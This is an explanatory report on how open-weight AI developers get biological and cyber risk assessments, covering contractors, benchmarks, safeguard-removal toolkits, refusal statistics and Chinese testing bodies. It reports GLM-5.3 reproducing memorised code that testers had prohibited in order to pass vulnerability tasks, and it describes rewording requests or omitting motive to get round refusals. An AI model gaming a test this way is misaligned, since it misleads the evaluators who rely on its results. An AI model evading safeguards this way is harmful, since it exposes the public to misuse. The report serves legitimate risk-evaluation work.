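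The AI Safety Fund is more open, because its research can help developers that paid nothing towards it. The Forum's founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up the $12 million fund in 2023, and the Forum took over its management in 2025. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and its second gave more than $5.2 million to 11, for work that included biosecurity and cybersecurity. According to the annual report, safety teams at AI developers can obtain the Virology Capabilities Test, a question set that the Fund supported, and the report does not restrict this to members. Some results remain unavailable. In late 2025, a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats was still awaiting a review of whether publishing it would be hazardous.

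The annual report and progress update describe no case of a non-member using the Forum's briefs to assess a model. No other documented case has come to light, though a systematic search of model cards might find one. Developers can follow public advice without citing it, so this is weak evidence that non-members haven't used the briefs, but the briefs' value to smaller developers is still unproven.

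### Whether the Forum should admit more developers

There are strong reasons to keep the most sensitive material within a small group. A collection of working jailbreaks is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and each additional company that holds it increases the risk of a leak. The admission conditions give members some reason to trust one another. Antitrust and export control law also limit what companies may share, and Meserole has asked for clearer guidance on those limits.

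Mistrust of some open-weight developers adds to the difficulty. Meserole warned Congress about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival's outputs against the rival's terms of service. He argued that releasing such a model openly gives criminals the copied abilities without the safeguards. Members are unlikely to share jailbreaks with a company they suspect of copying their models.

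This leaves out the developers with the least expertise, which is a problem for members too. The Forum concedes in its mitigations brief that safeguards on closed models may become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without safeguards. A member can spend heavily on protecting its own model and still face the same danger from a non-member's weights.

Non-members could use members' private tests without seeing the hazardous questions. A body like SecureBio could run the tests on a non-member's model and return the score with a page of interpretation. The Forum already suggests that evaluators, including those inside AI companies, consider sharing private test sets through trusted networks, and it names itself as an example of such a network. The Safety Fund could pay for a trial, although less than $2.8 million of its original $12 million remains after two rounds of grants.

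## What do contractors and independent researchers provide?

SecureBio, the non-profit that tested gpt-oss for OpenAI, sells much of what a developer without a biologist needs to assess biological risk. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that its AI team tripled in size in 2025, carried out "holistic prerelease assessments" for leading AI companies and licensed its tests to several of them. Irregular, a security research firm, does similar work on hacking. Unlike most outsiders, contractors like these can examine a model before its release, but their clients decide what they examine and often have a say in which findings become public.

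### What the assessors offer

A company that licenses one of SecureBio's tests gets expert-written questions but has to run the test and interpret the score itself, while one that commissions a full assessment gets specialists who can do both. SecureBio has also supplied several companies with training data and lists of dangerous biological topics, which help them remove hazardous documents before they train a model.

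Its best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical laboratory problems. It also has three private tests, which cover molecular biology, research problems that need rare expertise, and laboratory work with human pathogens. Two more tests evaluate AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Mueller and Donoughe report that agents can increasingly do work relevant to biosecurity, both in computer-based design and in laboratory experiments. Agents can also operate protein-design programs, but they apply their knowledge inconsistently over long tasks.

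Mueller and Donoughe name Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as companies whose model cards or risk policies cite SecureBio's tests. None is an obvious example of a smaller developer. SecureBio also has a research contract with CAISI and a share in a contract to provide biology tests for the EU's AI Office. Because the same small group of specialists helps the companies, the American government and the European regulator, results are easier to compare, but all of them could overlook a danger that SecureBio's tests miss.

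Mueller and Donoughe do not give prices. METR estimates that a leading virology test cost $0.4 million to create. A licence might therefore appeal to a small developer, since SecureBio can spread that cost over many clients and funders.

In cybersecurity, Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes three sets of tests: short technical tasks, simulated attacks with several dependent stages, and open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. Gray Swan, the company behind the public safety tracker, tests whether people can get around a model's safeguards or hijack it with hidden instructions.

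Both firms examined Beam, a large open-weight model, before its release, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is the first open-weight model from Reflection, an American company, so such help is evidently available to more than the leading closed developers. But Reflection has ample funding, and used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for one stage of Beam's training. A non-profit like Ai2 might find the same services much harder to afford.

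Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR, does not depend on fees from developers in the same way. According to RAND's *Canary*, the project is funded mainly by a large philanthropic commitment through the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED. Canary aims to evaluate models for misuse and autonomy risks before release and to share the results widely. Its page names no developer it has worked with or model it has tested, so it is unclear whether a smaller developer could get an assessment.

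### How xAI used outside biologists

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has described what outside experts contributed to its safeguards. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), it lists five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should withhold detailed help. These are planning, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous materials, understanding what makes a pathogen more harmful, and carrying out certain laboratory methods. xAI says it identified the steps "in close collaboration with" specialists at SecureBio, NIST, RAND and EBRC (the Engineering Biology Research Consortium).

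xAI needed people who could identify the narrow topics that would help someone make a weapon, because a filter that blocks every question about viruses would also block questions from nursing students. It then built automated filters that check conversations for those topics and return a brief refusal. SecureBio also helped xAI develop a private set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions.

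xAI presents this threshold as its own and does not say whether SecureBio considered it safe. If a model had a 5 per cent chance of answering any restricted request, someone who tried 14 different wordings would have about an even chance of getting an answer. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because a model may refuse some topics every time and others only occasionally. A biosecurity specialist would want to know which topics get through.

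The rule measures refusals, so it suits a closed model better than an open one. An open-weight developer could still use xAI's five steps, which are public, to choose which documents to remove from its training data.

xAI relied on outsiders for cybersecurity too. It cites independent assessments in which its models performed below a human professional on realistic tasks that required chaining many exploits. On that basis, it relies on the models' ordinary refusals to prevent cyber attacks. It does not name the assessors or give their scores, so readers cannot check whether the tests were demanding enough to support this decision.

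### How Reflection AI assessed Beam

Reflection used four of SecureBio's biology tests, so it did not have to write its own questions. It ran each test three times on Beam and on 12 other open-weight models. In three of the tests, every question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects exactly the correct ones. A model that guessed at random on each statement would have at most a 1 in 16 chance of getting a question right.

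The fourth test, World-Class Biology, requires written answers. Reflection had three language models mark these by majority vote, using explanations and marking guides from experts. A developer that trusts the models to apply the guides correctly can therefore score difficult answers without having a biologist read each one.

| SecureBio test | Questions | Beam, per cent | Expert reference, per cent | Beam's rank among 13 open models |
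|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 48.5 | 33 | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 37.9 | 14 | 8th |
| Virology, text questions only | 107 | 52 | 21.1 | Joint 3rd |
| Human pathogens | 100 | 61 | 31 | 1st |

The expert reference for virology, 21.1 per cent, is what the experts scored, while the reference for each of the other tests is a score that SecureBio says is above the typical expert's.

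Beam ranked in the middle on general biology but at or near the top on the two tests most relevant to weapons, so anyone who saw only the general scores would have underestimated it. But its first place on human pathogens means little in itself. GLM-5.2 scored 60.7 per cent, one correct answer fewer than Beam in 300 attempts, and on a test of 100 questions a gap of several points could easily be chance.

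All 13 models beat the expert reference on human pathogens, the weakest by 17 points. Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as Limited, the rating it uses when a model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam can meet that standard even if all of these models are dangerous, because the others score about as well.

The scores don't establish that the models are dangerous either. Mueller and Donoughe say it is still unclear how benchmark results translate into real-world risk, and the novices in the Hong trial mostly failed even with a model that had outscored virologists. Reflection notes that the tests do not measure whether a model improves anyone's laboratory work. Reflection made the judgment about risk itself, though SecureBio's questions gave it a much better basis than a general science test would have.

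Beam refused 4.9 per cent of the World-Class Biology questions, so Reflection ran at least this test on a version of the model that still refuses. Leaving out the refused questions raises the score only to 39.8 per cent. On the other three tests, Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers and did not report them separately. Reflection may therefore have underestimated what Beam knows about dangerous pathogens, which is a serious weakness because users can remove the model's refusals.

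Specialists might have been more useful earlier, when Reflection was filtering Beam's training data. Reflection says it removed duplicates, personal data and explicit material, and that future filtering will target individual harms. This suggests that it did not filter the data specifically for hazardous biology, although SecureBio supplies topic lists for that purpose.

### What access a contract secures

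Someone who tests a closed model without the developer's help has to use the public product, with its filters and account bans. A contract can remove those obstacles. xAI, for example, says it may give trusted safety auditors answers that it would withhold from the public.

This privilege matters less with an open-weight model. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, told RAND that her team had found removing the safeguards from open models "pretty trivial and low-cost". An outside team can therefore make its own version that doesn't refuse requests, so a contract mainly adds time.

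OpenAI's reviewers assessed gpt-oss early enough for the company to act on half of their recommendations before it published the weights. Z.ai could have used a similar opportunity with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Irregular tested the officially released version, but its results reached the press at the end of October, about nine weeks after the planned release, when Z.ai could use them only for its next model.

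A contractor can also ask the developer what was in the training data. This matters because a model may remember the code it is tested on. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately introduced into open-source code, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can identify what has changed, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Irregular had to infer the model's use of memory from records of its work. A tester with access to the training data could have searched it for the code and chosen different programs for the test.

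### Who decides what to test and publish

The client chooses which questions a contractor investigates. For gpt-oss, OpenAI limited what METR reviewed, and METR needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. Such restrictions can protect trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but they would also let a developer keep an unwelcome result from being published.

xAI reserves the right to redact what it publishes in order to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. It adds that it may show unredacted versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies. Nothing in this wording obliges xAI to show them to anyone. Stelling and colleagues found similarly discretionary language about important actions in most of the safety policies they rated, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

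Payment creates a further conflict of interest. An assessor that hopes to work for a developer again has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Without falsifying anything, it could accept a narrow set of questions or describe a worrying result gently. SecureBio is less exposed to this than a firm with only commercial clients, because it has government contracts and a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. However, it also receives grants from the Frontier Model Forum, which large AI companies fund.

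Some assessors also help build the models or safeguards they test. Gray Swan supplied Reflection with examples of jailbreaks and agent attacks for Beam's safety training, then tested how well Beam withstood attacks. Beam may therefore have done better on those tests than it would against an attacker who used different methods. SecureBio also supplies material for making models safer and evaluates models.

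There is no evidence that either organisation distorted a result, and banning such combinations would make it harder to find qualified assessors where specialists are scarce. A sensible precaution would be to have another firm test the model against attacks that were not used in its training. Developers could also agree in advance that the assessor may publish a short account of what it tested, what it could not test and what changes the client requested. METR's account of its gpt-oss review covered some of these points.

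Philanthropic funding like Canary's would reduce the pressure to please a paying client. Canary would still need developers to give it access to unreleased models, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could refuse access next time.

### What outsiders found without a contract

Independent testers don't need permission to study an open-weight model, and several have examined Z.ai's models. SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues produced their ratings, tested GLM-5.2 in 2026. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

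CAISI did record some refusals, most likely because the two organisations made different requests. The model never refused CAISI's exploit tasks when they stated no criminal purpose, so attackers may be able to avoid refusals by leaving out their motive, even without altering the weights.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models from ten developers. Refusal rates on prompts that models should refuse differed by more than 90 percentage points between the most and least cautious models. SecureBio also included 144 harmless prompts on related biology, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look ideal.

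The outside tests of hacking ability agree fairly well. Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own equipment and found it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though less reliable. This supports CAISI's (2026) comparison with Opus 4.6, which was based on different tests. Irregular does not name a client in its published account.

Irregular's results also help explain where GLM-5.2 fell short. On short tasks, the model showed technical depth comparable to that of the closed models, including in writing custom exploits. In the staged attacks, it often completed the early steps but never finished. This suggests that it lost track of long tasks rather than lacked hacking skill, a question UK AISI had left open.

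That weakness had shrunk by the time GLM-5.3 came out about two months later. The model completed three of Irregular's 13 staged attacks at least once each and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

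Anthropic's tests suggest a smaller gap. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of Anthropic's attempts, against 14 per cent for Anthropic's own Mythos model. Building one exploit takes less sustained work than carrying out a staged attack, so GLM-5.3 could be close to the leading models at building exploits but well behind them at staged attacks. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in how dangerous open models appear, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test.

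In some of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced code from memory, which the testers had explicitly prohibited, and used it to reach correct answers. A tester who counted only correct answers would have overestimated the model's ability to find new flaws. Anyone who buys an assessment should therefore ask whether the assessor read the model's working as well as its answers.

Reflection, a rival developer, has published some of the most useful evidence on biology. In its comparison, GLM-5.2 scored highest on the virology questions, at 56.4 per cent, and Kimi K3 scored highest on both general tests. These tests measure whether answers are correct, which CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 does not. Reflection benefits when its rivals score highly, because Beam's Limited rating depends on the comparison. Its figures are still valuable, and other organisations with access to SecureBio's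 tests could check them.

RAND's team evaluated a few open-weight models for biological risk and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of the leading models. Guerra cautions that getting information from a model is a small step towards an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She says it is very hard to test the risk across all these steps, so researchers rely on tests of individual parts. Contractors face the same difficulty, however much access the developer provides.

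Outsiders also choose which models to study, and they tend to pick the strongest or most prominent. SaferAI, Irregular and Anthropic all tested models from Z.ai. Reflection's comparison of 13 models includes none from Mistral, Xiaomi or Ai2, so those developers would have to approach SecureBio or another assessor to get biology scores for their models.

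## How far can public benchmarks and tools replace specialists?

A developer without a biologist or a security expert can download thousands of test questions, dozens of hacking puzzles and the software to run them. Its engineers could have scores within days. Specialists have already done part of the work by writing the questions, but they did not write them for the developer's particular model, and someone still has to interpret the scores.

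### What engineers can run by themselves

The usual starting point in biology is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves and stand in for more dangerous knowledge. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of AI agents in biology, treats WMDP as the most standard biosafety benchmark available.

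WMDP now barely distinguishes between capable models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 86 per cent for both Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, 83 for Qwen3-Coder and 78 for Code World Model. The last two are programming models, so a high score does not indicate a special aptitude for biology.

Other tests come closer to laboratory work. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) combines WMDP with three of them, ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio provides the VCT's 322 questions on request, subject to export restrictions, to organisations with a track record in biosecurity or AI safety, including model developers. A start-up releasing its first model might not qualify.

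Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on the VCT, even with internet access. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 per cent, and SecureBio reports that an unreleased model has since set a new record. A developer therefore learns little from its own model beating the experts, since even a "Lite" model does. Scores can still rise, because the best open model in Reflection AI's comparison got 44 per cent of the text-only questions wrong.

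Cybersecurity tests are becoming too easy faster. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that evaluations expected to stay difficult for years are saturated within months. Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, has an open-source licence, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench*. Anthropic considers it saturated because two of its models scored 100 per cent. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that Cybench may still be useful for weaker models. The security company depthfirst makes a similar complaint about another public test in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* and adds that a test can stop being informative before any model reaches 100 per cent.

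| Test | What a model has to do | Who may use it | Is it saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Answer multiple-choice questions on weapons-related science and hacking | Anyone | Nearly, in biology |
| ProtocolQA | Correct one error in a laboratory procedure | Anyone | Not in August 2025, when the models OpenAI tried scored below experts |
| BioLP-bench | Give long answers about 11 laboratory protocols | Anyone | Unclear; three Amazon models scored between 11 and 24 per cent |
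| VCT | Solve practical problems in virology experiments | Organisations with a relevant record, on request | No, but leading models beat experts |
| Cybench | Solve 40 hacking puzzles | Anyone | Yes, for leading models |
| CyberGym Level 1 | Trigger known flaws in software, given its source code | Anyone | Yes, according to depthfirst |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on real flaws in V8 | Anyone | Not in July 2026, when leading American models averaged 76 per cent |

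Inspect is free software from UK AISI that anyone can use to test a model. It sends each task to the model, provides tools in an isolated environment if the task needs them, records every step and calculates a score. A companion library contains ready-made versions of many public tests, including WMDP and Cybench. Inspect can't become saturated as those tests can, because it only runs them.

The Safety Gap Toolkit (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) automates part of a tampered-model evaluation by comparing an open-weight model before and after its safeguards are removed. It removes them by retraining the model or editing its weights directly. To estimate the model's "effective dangerous capabilities", it multiplies the model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of harmful requests the model complies with.

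Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests. Its score is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If it complies with 95 per cent after its safeguards are removed, the score rises to 0.76, so the safety gap is 0.72. These invented figures resemble what Dombrowski and colleagues found in Meta's Llama 3 models. The original models typically complied with under 5 per cent of the dangerous requests and those with safeguards removed with up to 95 per cent, while accuracy barely changed.

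A developer could run the whole toolkit without a biologist, but no biologist checked the harmful requests it uses. A language model wrote them, and another model discarded those it classed as safe. The estimate also depends on accuracy on WMDP, which is saturated. If every model scores about 85 per cent, differences in the final figure almost entirely reflect differences in compliance. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the toolkit may overestimate the danger if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at WMDP's harmless ones.

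The toolkit is also limited by model size. On a server with eight Nvidia H100 processors, it can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters. Most popular open models are far smaller, but the largest Qwen 3.8-Max is eight times that limit.

### How specialists built a reusable biology test

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework is meant to capture specialists' knowledge of an entire biological attack, including the parts that have little to do with biology. Researchers at the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group developed it for bacterial threats only. The AI Safety Fund supported the work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

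*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten biosecurity experts, whose backgrounds included medical research, intelligence and the FBI, helped divide an attack into nine categories and identified 117 tasks within them. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The team included the non-experts because an amateur will ask different questions from a microbiologist.

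The researchers removed questions that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI. They merged duplicates and set aside questions about terrorism in general. This left 1,361 questions, which served as the outline for the test.

The next stage produced the prompts that a tester gives to a model. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, report collecting more than 7,000 candidates from people writing online, red-team exercises and existing benchmarks. The team removed duplicates, checked quality and kept prompts that could reveal uplift, meaning those that people could not easily answer with ordinary search tools. The finished Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) has 1,010 prompts.

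The team restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because the list could serve as a blueprint for an attack. The team also withheld details of four of the nine categories from the public paper, though people with an established record in AI safety can request them. B3 has no answer key, so a leaked copy would reveal less and developers could not train a model on the correct answers.

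When a benchmark has no answer key, however, someone has to mark the answers. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) needed 15 experts to trial B3 on one open model, and each expert rated roughly 200 to 400 responses (*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*). They argue that this is cheaper than a full red-team exercise, but a developer with no specialists still could not do it. A language model could mark the answers instead, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, but OpenAI first checked its automated marker against a biosecurity expert.

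### What a perfect refusal score means

Suppose a developer sends its model 30 harmful requests and the model complies with none. If the model's true compliance rate is p, and the requests are independent draws from the relevant population, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^30. Setting that probability to 5 per cent gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.095.

The developer can therefore put a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 9.5 per cent on the compliance rate. A model that complied with 9.5 per cent of such requests would still complete this test with no failures one time in 20. To bring the bound below 1 per cent, the developer would need 299 requests with no failures.

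Real requests are seldom independent. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how models respond to risky biomedical requests, has 480 prompts, 20 for each of 24 scenarios. If a model refused all 480 and they were independent, the upper bound would be 0.6 per cent. But a model that treats a scenario as dangerous may refuse every version of it. If all 20 versions of each scenario produced the same response, the test would contain only 24 independent results, and the bound would be 11.7 per cent. The true bound lies between these two figures, but it can't be calculated from the number of prompts alone.

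Capability tests have the same problem. Ackerman and colleagues point out that 10 or 20 questions in a large set may depend on the same knowledge. A model that learns it would seem to have improved much more broadly than it had.

Test requests may also differ from those an attacker would send. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested ten commercial models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median model gave an unsafe response to 33.8 per cent of direct requests, and to 86.0 per cent of the same requests when reframed to get round safeguards. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and has an interest in finding such weaknesses. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that a bound calculated from direct requests may not hold if an attacker reframes them.

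A developer could also measure the wrong system by accident. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) counts refusals by the model separately from requests that the provider's filter blocks. A developer that tested its model through its own online service without making this distinction might count blocked requests as refusals by the model. Even without that mistake, the bound would apply only to the model as released, as the results for Llama 3 show.

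### Choosing the threat

Someone has to decide whose misuse a test should represent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, offers example wording that a developer could borrow. It describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier. A test of laboratory troubleshooting makes sense for that group, but a developer more worried about trained scientists using AI to design proteins would need different tests.

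Specialists also disagree about which pathogens to include. The example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* treats a virology test as informative even though the test does not specifically cover pathogens that people have used as weapons. Ackerman and colleagues object that such substitutes may mislead. Less advice has been published on laboratory work with the most dangerous bacteria than with common ones, but more has been published on their history as weapons, so a model could be either more or less capable with them than with common bacteria. An engineer would have little basis for choosing between these positions.

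*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, recommends choosing tasks that match successive steps towards harm, so that testers can estimate whether a model could complete the whole sequence. A developer that ran only WMDP and the VCT could not make that estimate.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A low score may mean the tester did not give the model enough time, computing power or help. In UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attempted simulated attacks with different computing budgets. Each tenfold increase in budget added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found that success on Cybench climbed steadily with spending. If a developer's scores are still rising at the largest budget it can afford, it should treat the final score as a minimum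 estimate of the model's ability.

Refusals can also hide ability. *Beyond Success Rate* has no Cybench result for Claude Fable 5 because the model refused the tasks. The Safety Gap Toolkit avoids this problem on multiple-choice tests by checking which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. This works even if the model would have refused to reply.

The method a tester uses to remove safeguards can also affect the results. When Dombrowski and colleagues retrained models to remove their refusals, the quality of the models' written answers to harmless questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Editing the weights directly caused little loss. The multiple-choice scores did not show this difference, so a developer could damage its model during testing without noticing and wrongly conclude that an attacker would get poor answers. Good engineers could catch this without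 a biologist by trying both methods.

### Spotting questions the model has seen

Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers may tune their models for well-known tests. Irregular read records of GLM-5.3's work and found that the model was relying on remembered code. Inspect keeps such records, but someone with security experience has to recognise when a model has recalled an answer instead of finding a flaw.

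There is less direct evidence of contamination in biology. WMDP's questions and answers are public, so a high score could partly reflect memorisation. If a developer's own model has memorised the answers, it will look more dangerous than it is, which at least encourages caution. But if rival models have memorised them, those models will seem more capable than they are, and the developer may underestimate the marginal risk of its own release. Testing models on new questions would help show whether they have memorised the answers, but a specialist has to write those questions.

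### Deciding what a score implies

In the B3 trial, how risky the model appears depends on which score a reader uses. Experts rated 87.7 per cent of the model's responses at least mostly accurate, which earned it an F under the cautious version of the marking scheme. But only 42.3 per cent reached the cautious threshold for completeness, and 17.8 per cent crossed the threshold for public safety concern. Ten per cent crossed all three thresholds. Ackerman and colleagues gave the model a B+ overall and judged its risk relatively low.

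A developer that measured only accuracy would have seen the F. The B+ depends on where the researchers set their thresholds and how they combined the measures, so it isn't objective either. But they had experts' ratings of whether the answers were complete and harmful, which a multiple-choice test does not provide.

An average score can also hide a dangerous capability. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75 per cent of a test's questions on practical know-how, but whose correct answers together give fairly complete instructions for one weapons task. Its score of 25 per cent would look reassuring to anyone who did not check which questions it got right.

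High benchmark scores have not reliably predicted practical help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 answered 60 to 75 per cent of WMDP questions correctly, while earlier studies of various models found no significant benefit over the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a 4.16-fold improvement among novices who used AI for biology tasks on a computer. The Hong trial, conducted in a real laboratory, found no significant difference on its main measure. The same review describes a test in which a model's refusals were a poor indicator of how risky its protein designs were.

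Benchmarks can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that several early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but the difference was hard to see until more difficult tests such as ExploitBench came out. A developer relying on the older scores could have concluded that the two models posed similar risks.

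Public tests are therefore most useful to a developer whose model is well behind those already available. Such a developer can compare its results with SecureBio's public dashboard of its biology scores for models from nine companies. If the model scores far below existing open models on several unsaturated tests, with its refusals removed and a generous computing budget, the developer can reasonably argue that release would add little risk, unless it trained the model heavily on virology. A developer whose model scores near the top can't make this argument from public tests alone. It would need a specialist at least to choose further tests and read a sample of the model's answers.

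## How do Chinese open-weight developers obtain assessments?

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* says Chinese companies overwhelmingly dominate the field. But these companies can't easily use the assessors available to an American start-up. CAISI is part of a rival government, the Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members, and SecureBio's virology test is subject to export restrictions. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* reports that Anthropic bans Chinese developers from using its products. This makes it harder for them to compare their own models with Claude. Their most practical options are therefore in China.

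### Who tests models in China

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published some of the most detailed Chinese tests for severe risks. In its first report, from July 2025, it examined recent leading models in seven areas, including hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It judged them against red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development or release. Every model the lab tested fell in the green or yellow zone. Open-weight developers can't control deployment, so they can't fully meet the conditions for a model in the yellow zone.

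The lab's February 2026 update to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers five areas. It adds 17 hacking scenarios but leaves out biology, so a developer looking for help with biological risk will find more in the older report. The lab may have considered new biology results too hazardous to publish, or it may have had none.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, is the closest thing China has to a state testing body. In July 2025 it released risk ratings for nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two DeepSeek models, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, and presumably rated the other two high. People can learn little about a model's biological or hacking risks from a single rating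 for safety and security. CAICT has also made most of its reported results anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which models did badly. It has since launched a 2026 round and is recruiting companies through an industry alliance.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks. This finding matters less for downloaded weights because it concerns safeguards.

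Concordia AI, which describes itself as an independent social enterprise, runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It covers risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of human control. In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the platform's risk index had risen by 31 per cent for hacking and 38 per cent for biology, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

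Later reports are harder to interpret. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in May 2026, but by August the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Both could be true if the models' abilities improved faster than their safeguards. Concordia AI also launched a new version of the platform in July, so some of the increase may come from changes in the tests.

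The standards committee TC260, formally the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, writes guidance that testers may follow. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab and co-wrote its risk evaluations, chairs the committee's AI safety working group. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team, a police research institute and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. People with testing experience therefore help write the standards. However, none of these institutions specialises in biology, so TC260 would need outside experts to set a threshold for how much help a model can give with a pathogen.

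China also has a counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment for the country's AI governance. There is no public sign that the association or any other body described here has tested a named open-weight model before its release.

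### What Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend

Concordia AI has also helped write two guides to managing severe risks. It wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* with Shanghai AI Lab in July 2026. In November, it and Z.ai adapted that guide to downloadable models in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Much of the July guide depends on developers checking who their customers are, filtering their requests and overseeing how they use the model. None of this works on downloaded copies, so the November guide moves most of the effort to before release. Its advice covers only models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the best available models.

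The process has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk and governing all of these steps. Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software. In the first stage, it would list the ways open weights make misuse or accidents worse. For example, criminals could remove the model's refusals, and a hospital could weaken them by accident while adapting the model to its own records. The list would not include loss of human control, because Concordia AI and Z.ai see no substantial evidence that open weights make that risk worse.

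To set thresholds, the company would start with the red and yellow lines in the July guide and then judge how much extra caution an open release needs. Concordia AI and Z.ai give four dimensions for this:

- *Deployment environment (E)* covers where the model runs and who oversees it. With open weights, that includes a private computer with no oversight at all.
- *Threat source (T)* covers who or what could cause the harm. The people range from ordinary users, through skilled developers and professional teams, to actors with resources comparable to the developer's own.
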